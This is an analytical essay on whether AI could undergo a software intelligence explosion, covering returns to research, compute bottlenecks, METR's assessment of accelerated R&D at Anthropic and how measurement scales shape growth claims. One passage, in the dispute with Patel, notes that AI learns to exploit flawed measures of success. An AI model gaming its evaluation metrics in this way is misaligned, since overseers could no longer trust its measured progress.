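Walsh suggests that intelligence has limits of its own, perhaps not far above the human level. Such limits might apply no matter how much hardware a machine had, so physics can't be used to rule them out. But the limits that shaped the human brain are mostly biological. The brain has to run on 20 watts and fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution, under these restrictions, had reached the highest useful level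 of intelligence.

The comparison with other apes also counts against a ceiling just above the human brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is less than two doublings. That modest increase in hardware accompanied a vast increase in what the species could do, though wiring and culture explain part of the difference. Silicon alone probably has room for several more doublings of efficiency, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain.

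The next table shows how many brains' worth of computing 100 megawatts could supply. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need to exceed the level in the last row to match the brain.

| Operations per second needed to match a brain | Rubin site | At the silicon limit | At the Landauer limit (10 erasures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 70 million | 12 billion | 350 trillion |
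| 10¹⁵ | 700,000 | 120 million | 3.5 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 7,000 | 1.2 million | 35 billion |
| 10²¹ | 0.7 | 120 | 3.5 million |

Only the last row gives any support to the idea that hardware will stop improving near human level, and even there the silicon limit allows computing power equal to 120 brains at a single site. An objection based on hardware could hold only if the brain were far more powerful than Carlsmith thinks likely and silicon had no successor.

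Walsh's objection could still hold for some abilities. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. People may already be close to the ceiling on tasks like these. But a ceiling would rule out superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it only if it applied across most tasks, and to groups as well as individuals. A million fast AIs working together would then have to do no better than tens of thousands of human experts.

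Superintelligence in Chalmers's sense requires a single mind far more intelligent than the best human, so a limit that kept individual minds below that level would rule it out. Hardware capacity beyond the brain's makes such a mind more plausible, but doesn't prove that anyone could design one.

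## Whether software can keep improving when hardware stands still

Hardware can still improve a lot before it reaches physical limits, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Software can change much faster. Better training methods, better data and more efficient code get more work out of the same chips, and an AI company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. A software intelligence explosion would need no new hardware. Whether one is possible depends on how much extra research each improvement allows, and on how much harder the next improvement is to find.

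### A workforce that grows with its own output

GovAI sets out the standard model in the supplementary material to its 2026 paper. Suppose AI does all the AI research and the number of chips never changes. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research labour, E, is then proportional to A. The speed of progress comes from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

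rate of improvement in A = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The number λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size doubles A at regular intervals indefinitely, whereas if β is 1, each doubling takes that staff twice as long as the last.

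Because E is proportional to A, the equation becomes

rate of improvement in A = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the familiar power equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β, or λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the extra researchers cannot make up for the harder problems.

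The table shows how long software efficiency takes to double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | β | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 years |

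When r is 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 9.2 years, although a real feedback loop could not, because every cycle takes some minimum time. When r is 0.8, progress keeps slowing but still produces a thousandfold gain within 25 years. A value below 1 therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion but not superintelligence, which developers might also reach without feedback.

GovAI uses this model to estimate how fast progress could accelerate. It averages estimates from three fields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

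The averaged λ is suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

At GovAI's tenfold speed-up, software would also be doubling every two weeks, and the equation would be only two months from reaching infinity. But a large training run can take three months or more, and the third doubling in the calculation takes only 2.6 months. To keep to this schedule, developers would need bigger gains from each run, or improvements that don't require a new run, such as better tools for an existing model.

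But the calculation leaves out a sudden increase in the workforce. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses roughly half a million tokens to do research that would take a person one working day. If AI matched expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands. If research required only thinking, even the first doubling would be much faster than doublings are today.

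### How large r is

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI research would accelerate once AI had fully automated it. They compared the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth in research input and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects this and other estimates of r and adds a new one.

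| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

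Most central values are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. The inputs are also rough. For example, Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who have published papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

A more serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly during the period these estimates cover, and some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only because of that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but much less in small ones. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the size of the training run.

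Software could keep improving even if hardware stopped. A company that froze its hardware today would still have enormous computers, and new ideas that work at that size would still help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gundlach's team found software efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. But ideas that help only on even larger computers would be useless, so r would probably be lower with fixed hardware than in the historical data.

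GovAI also gives reasons why r might be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after an AI model's main training run, and the standard equation counts researchers but ignores their quality. If a brilliant researcher can solve problems that no number of mediocre ones could, a more capable AI adds more than the equation accounts for.

### Thinkers still need experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If hardware stands still, a thousand times as many thinkers have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Suppose the two are equally important at first, and AI then multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000 while the compute for experiments stays the same:

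| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | None |

Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, a software explosion still requires only that r is above 1. If they are complements, the fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on research, and an explosion would happen only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that even a fixed staff of human researchers would cause one.

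In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. The 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

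Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments near the size of frontier models, since small experiments may reveal little about the largest models. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms would not remove this bottleneck, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models by the same factor.

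The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. The exact fraction doesn't matter, because the method relies on changes over time. But keeping the fraction constant also keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they admit that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

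Researchers already use very small experiments to predict how larger models will behave. GovAI thinks further research might improve these predictions, but considers the evidence on compute mixed. The uncertainty about compute seems at least as important as the uncertainty about r, because even an r of 1.9 would not produce a software explosion if thinkers were useless without more experiments.

### Three models, three conditions

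Tadepalli objects that in standard models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In these models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

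A software explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks AI can't, which slows everything else down. With Tadepalli's baseline figures, automating half the tasks could raise research capacity at most sixfold, no matter how many AI workers were available. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared across all of it.

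Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45 and for efficiency at 1.07, and both have to be above 1. The capability figure relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli assumes that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work. That share may be too high, because real AI research may contain far more long tasks than the tests do.

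A software explosion occurred in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's objection still applies even to simulations in which both conditions hold.

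Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI was already useful enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- the increase in research productivity from a one-point rise in AI capability
- the increase in capability from better software

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

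The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate were accurate and AI had given no benefit in early 2025, productivity would have risen by only 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

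Cunningham and colleagues add that the benefit per point is probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than this average suggests. The result also depends heavily on r, the returns to research. If r were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent would be enough.

| Model | How much research AI does | Estimate | Needed for acceleration |
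|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | All of it | r between 1.2 and 1.9 | Above 1 |
| Tadepalli | A growing share, but never all | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability | Both above 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | As much as it did up to mid-2026 | 9 per cent per index point | Above 15 per cent |

The three results disagree less than they seem to, because AI could be too weak to sustain an acceleration in 2026 but sustain one later, once it can do nearly all the research. GovAI cites Cunningham's paper when it says AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

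### What has happened at Anthropic

The best evidence about AI's current effect on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

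Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement behind this. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

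METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid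 slowdown calls*.

Anthropic was more cautious in its public report of August 2026, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In that version, Anthropic also said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

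Anthropic's own figures, which GovAI and Cunningham and colleagues collect, show larger changes:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent to over 80 per cent | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1 to 26 per cent | March to August 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many | 2024 to mid-2026 |
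| Productivity, as staff estimated it | About 4 times as high | Reported in April 2026 |
| Speed of model improvement, as METR estimated it | About 2 times as fast | Since October 2025 |

The gains get smaller as the measures move from writing code towards better models, although the dates and methods differ. This is consistent with other parts of research holding progress back. The staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its questions and how they were framed.

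Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more productive researchers had become, though some colleagues disagreed with the method. If engineers once spent half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of that work, they could produce only twice as much code even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work limits output less than in this example, or that much of the new code is less useful. A reader described the second possibility, saying that programmers could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

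METR's assessment and Anthropic's figures can't settle whether software could keep improving on fixed hardware, because the computing power available for AI kept growing throughout this period. A doubling in speed could also be a one-time gain, as when a better tool makes every researcher twice as productive. An explosion would require the faster progress to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

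### The dispute in late 2026

Some observers now expect full automation of AI research within a year or two. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

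Recent surprises are a reason to take such forecasts seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But full automation does not guarantee an explosion, because progress could still slow down if r is below 1 or if experiments are the bottleneck.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives one of the fuller arguments for a takeoff in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He expects superintelligence by 2030, though he accepts that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results, and AI research offers many such checks, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen. AI could therefore become very good at AI research before it is good at most other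 jobs. Patel expects such a system to make as much progress in one year as developers made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to create AI with general abilities.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining a good measure is most of the problem, because AI learns to exploit flawed ones. Patel suggested tests that would be harder to game, such as mastering an unfamiliar video game or discovering general relativity from texts written before 1700. Passing these tests would be a convincing sign of general ability. But the relativity test would give little guidance, because a system that tries thousands of small changes needs feedback on which ones helped long before it can produce a theory of gravity.

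Evidence about the role of data can support both sides. Cunningham and colleagues count AI's dependence on data as evidence against an acceleration. Patel and a student compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and also found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered text and generated artificial examples, which they can do without expertise in other subjects. AI could automate this work if it remains the main way to improve data, but not if better models need new evidence from laboratories or experts.

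Sceptics also doubt that rapid progress in one part of AI research would spread to the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end when the algorithms that AI cannot speed up become the bottleneck. AI might also get much better at AI research and mathematics without improving as much at work that is harder to check, which would fall short of superintelligence.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI will help to build better models, but distinguishes this from AI's wider effects on society. Those effects also depend on how quickly people adopt the technology, and the essay argues that more capable models may not remove the barriers to adoption. This is a good reason to expect slower economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt a software explosion, which could take place almost entirely inside a few AI companies.

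The case for a takeoff has become stronger because AI now does a substantial amount of AI research and progress at Anthropic has sped up. The case for a takeoff on fixed hardware is much less certain, because it also requires that r stay above 1 without growth in computing power and that thinking make up for scarce experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI in place of the human labour, or asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

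## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Estimates of r are based on doublings of software efficiency, which can be measured by the computing needed to do a fixed job. Intelligence has no agreed unit. "Exponential" and "infinite" describe numbers, so whether intelligence grows exponentially can depend on how someone turns ability into a number.

Ord separates two problems in measuring intelligence. First, researchers disagree about what to measure. Most benchmarks record the share of tasks a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Second, even if everyone agreed which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to say how much more. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. He then defines the singularity as exponential growth on an "appropriate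 and reasonable scale", but doesn't say which scale that is.

### A straight line or an exponential

Felten's case for diminishing returns, made for Princeton CITP, began with a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

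Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is really exponential progress. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that an exponential version of the ratings would make exactly the same predictions. It uses the odds, meaning the points a player wins for each point lost:

odds = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

Felten put the historical gain at about 50 rating points a year. The table shows how a program improving at that rate would do against its original version.

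| Years | Rating gain | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 18 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,600 |

Felten still considered Elo the natural measure, because chess officials chose it long before anyone argued about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. But moving up a class also multiplies the odds by the same factor each time, about 3.2, so the classes fit a scale based on odds too. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only put players in order, and that any number assigned to that order is arbitrary. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess".

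He also expected both curves to flatten soon, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes no mistakes in half its games. Against a perfect player, it should score evenly in those games and so earn at least a quarter of the points overall, which puts its rating at most about 200 points below the perfect player's. Felten cited research that put perfect play at around 3600. Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the best engines now have ratings above that. The estimate may have been too low, or today's ratings may not be comparable with those it was based on.

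### More computing power, and how much more skill?

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined five fields and concluded that exponential increases in computing power bring only linear improvements. Thorstad relies on this finding to argue that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
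|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points |
| Go | 246 rating points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | A third of a degree |
| Predicting protein structures | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | 43 percentage points in the success rate |

The chess figure may overstate the effect of hardware, because algorithms also improved over the same period. But it is close to the 200 points that the designers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, expected from a tenfold increase in speed.

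A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by four. Measured by those odds, playing strength grows as computing power raised to the power 0.6. In chess and Go, this measure removes the contrast that Thompson and colleagues draw between their result and the power laws economists usually assume. Returns still diminish, since doubling the computing power multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Even the diminishing returns depend on the scale used to measure skill. Suppose two players play a pair of games without draws, and we define skill as the chance of winning both divided by the chance of losing both. This squares the odds of winning a single game. Ten times the computing power now multiplies skill by 16, and doubling the computing power multiplies skill by 2.3, so returns increase.

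This undermines Felten's argument. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, but the answer depends on which measure of chess skill corresponds to the speed at which machines improve. In each row below, improvement starts at 10 per cent a year.

| Speed of improvement follows | Growth exponent (p) | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rating (Felten's case) | None; growth is barely faster than linear | 395 years |
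| The odds in one game | 0.6 | About 130 years |
| The odds over a pair of games | 1.2 | About 30 years |

In the last row, capability would reach infinity after about fifty years. We cannot determine from the chess record which row is right. That would require direct evidence about how quickly better machines improve their successors.

Thompson and colleagues' result is more convincing where people care about the unit itself. A company pays for each well it drills, so 43 more successes per hundred wells is a real gain on any scale. But the straight line cannot continue for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The finding is good evidence about how much computing power particular results require, but much weaker evidence about how hardware affects intelligence in general.

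### What a logarithm cannot remove

Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot remove a literal singularity. Ord notes that if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. For example, the base-2 logarithm of the hyperbola 1/(1−t) is only 10 when the hyperbola reaches 1,024 and about 20 when it reaches a million, but it too passes every finite level before t = 1.

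Squaring the measure of capability cannot remove a singularity, which occurs when the growth exponent is above 1. If capability grows at a rate proportional to capability raised to the power p, its square grows with exponent 1 + (p − 1)/2, which is above 1 exactly when p is. The chess example gave different answers because it changed the scale for the speed of improvement but not for capability itself.

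Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the measure. The function 2^(2^t) grows faster than any ordinary exponential, but its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly.

A measure with a maximum is different. Suppose an AI's reliability on some task rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent over a year:

| t (years) | Reliability | Average number of attempts up to the first failure |
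|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3/4 | 75% | 4 |
| 15/16 | 93.75% | 16 |
| 1023/1024 | 99.9% | 1,024 |
| 1 | 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column is the hyperbola 1/(1−t) again. It goes to infinity at the end of the year, although the only change is that the AI has stopped making mistakes at one task. Ord compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates.

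Error rates can also make steady progress look sudden. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten imagines an AI whose error rate falls exponentially, and assumes that people use it only once it beats them. If people get 10 per cent of decisions wrong and the AI's error rate halves every year, the share of correct decisions stays at 90 per cent until the AI catches up, then rises to 95 per cent after one year and 97.5 per cent after two. Half of the possible benefit comes in that first year, so over a long period the curve looks like a single step. Felten took this as a reason to doubt an explosion. One reader asked whether a sudden step from below human ability to near perfection might itself be a kind of singularity. Such a step in most fields at once would change the world, even though nothing would have become infinite.

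### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is a much broader measure than a chess rating. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

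The time a task takes people may not be an even measure of its difficulty for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

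Errors that affect every task equally matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

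By 2026 METR was running out of suitable tasks. As of January, it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and in May it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

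METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI was weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff thought none of the tests that AIs designed for them were useful. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show clear progress, but they only rank the models and don't measure how fast they are improving.

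An AI could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a task for each hour the task would take a human. Its 50 per cent horizon is 69 hours. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises the horizon to 693 hours, but raises success on a ten-hour task only from 90 to 99 per cent. If the risk fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite. Ord points out that such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve far harder problems with less computing.

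A longer horizon also does not translate directly into faster research. A theory of self-improvement needs to make that conversion, and METR (2026) explains that doing so requires data on how long people spend instructing an AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

### A score with a maximum

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of general intelligence that cannot go to infinity. It covers every environment that a computer program could generate, from simple games to whole simulated worlds. In each one, an agent can earn a total reward between 0 and 1. Its score is

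the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × expected reward

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. Universal AI, the theoretical limit that Genewein and colleagues place above superintelligence, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find K in every case. The weights also depend on the programming language used to define K.

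A toy version with three environments, whose programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, shows what the maximum does to comparisons:

| Environment | Weight | Person's reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total score | | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The machine's total score is only 34 per cent higher than the person's, although it earns nine times the person's reward in the most complex environment. No machine could score a hundred times as much as the person. On such a measure, infinite intelligence is impossible, and intelligence a hundred times the human level may be too. "Far above human" still has a clear meaning, because we can identify what the machine does well and people do badly.

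### What each claim needs

| Claim | What the measure must provide | Can taking logarithms change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine outperforms tens of thousands of experts | A ranking that includes groups of people | No |
| AI goes from human level to that level within a year | The same ranking, and a calendar | No |
| Intelligence grows exponentially, or faster | A scale on which equal steps or ratios mean something | Yes |
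| Intelligence passes every finite level by some date | A measure with no maximum | No |

Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires only a ranking, because their benchmark is a contest that a machine either wins or loses. Chalmers's definition also requires a way to compare gaps, because the machine must be as far above the best human as that person is above a mouse. If the mouse scores 1 and the person scores 10, the machine must score 19 if gaps are measured as differences, but 100 if they are measured as ratios.

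Some argue that growth is explosive because each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, and others reply that returns diminish. Both claims need a scale for measuring the gains. Modellers often avoid having to find a scale for intelligence by measuring efficiency instead, since doubling the number of AI workers has a clear meaning. Ord objects that this describes an explosion in efficiency or labour rather than in intelligence. He adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at work whose results nobody has a clear way to rate.
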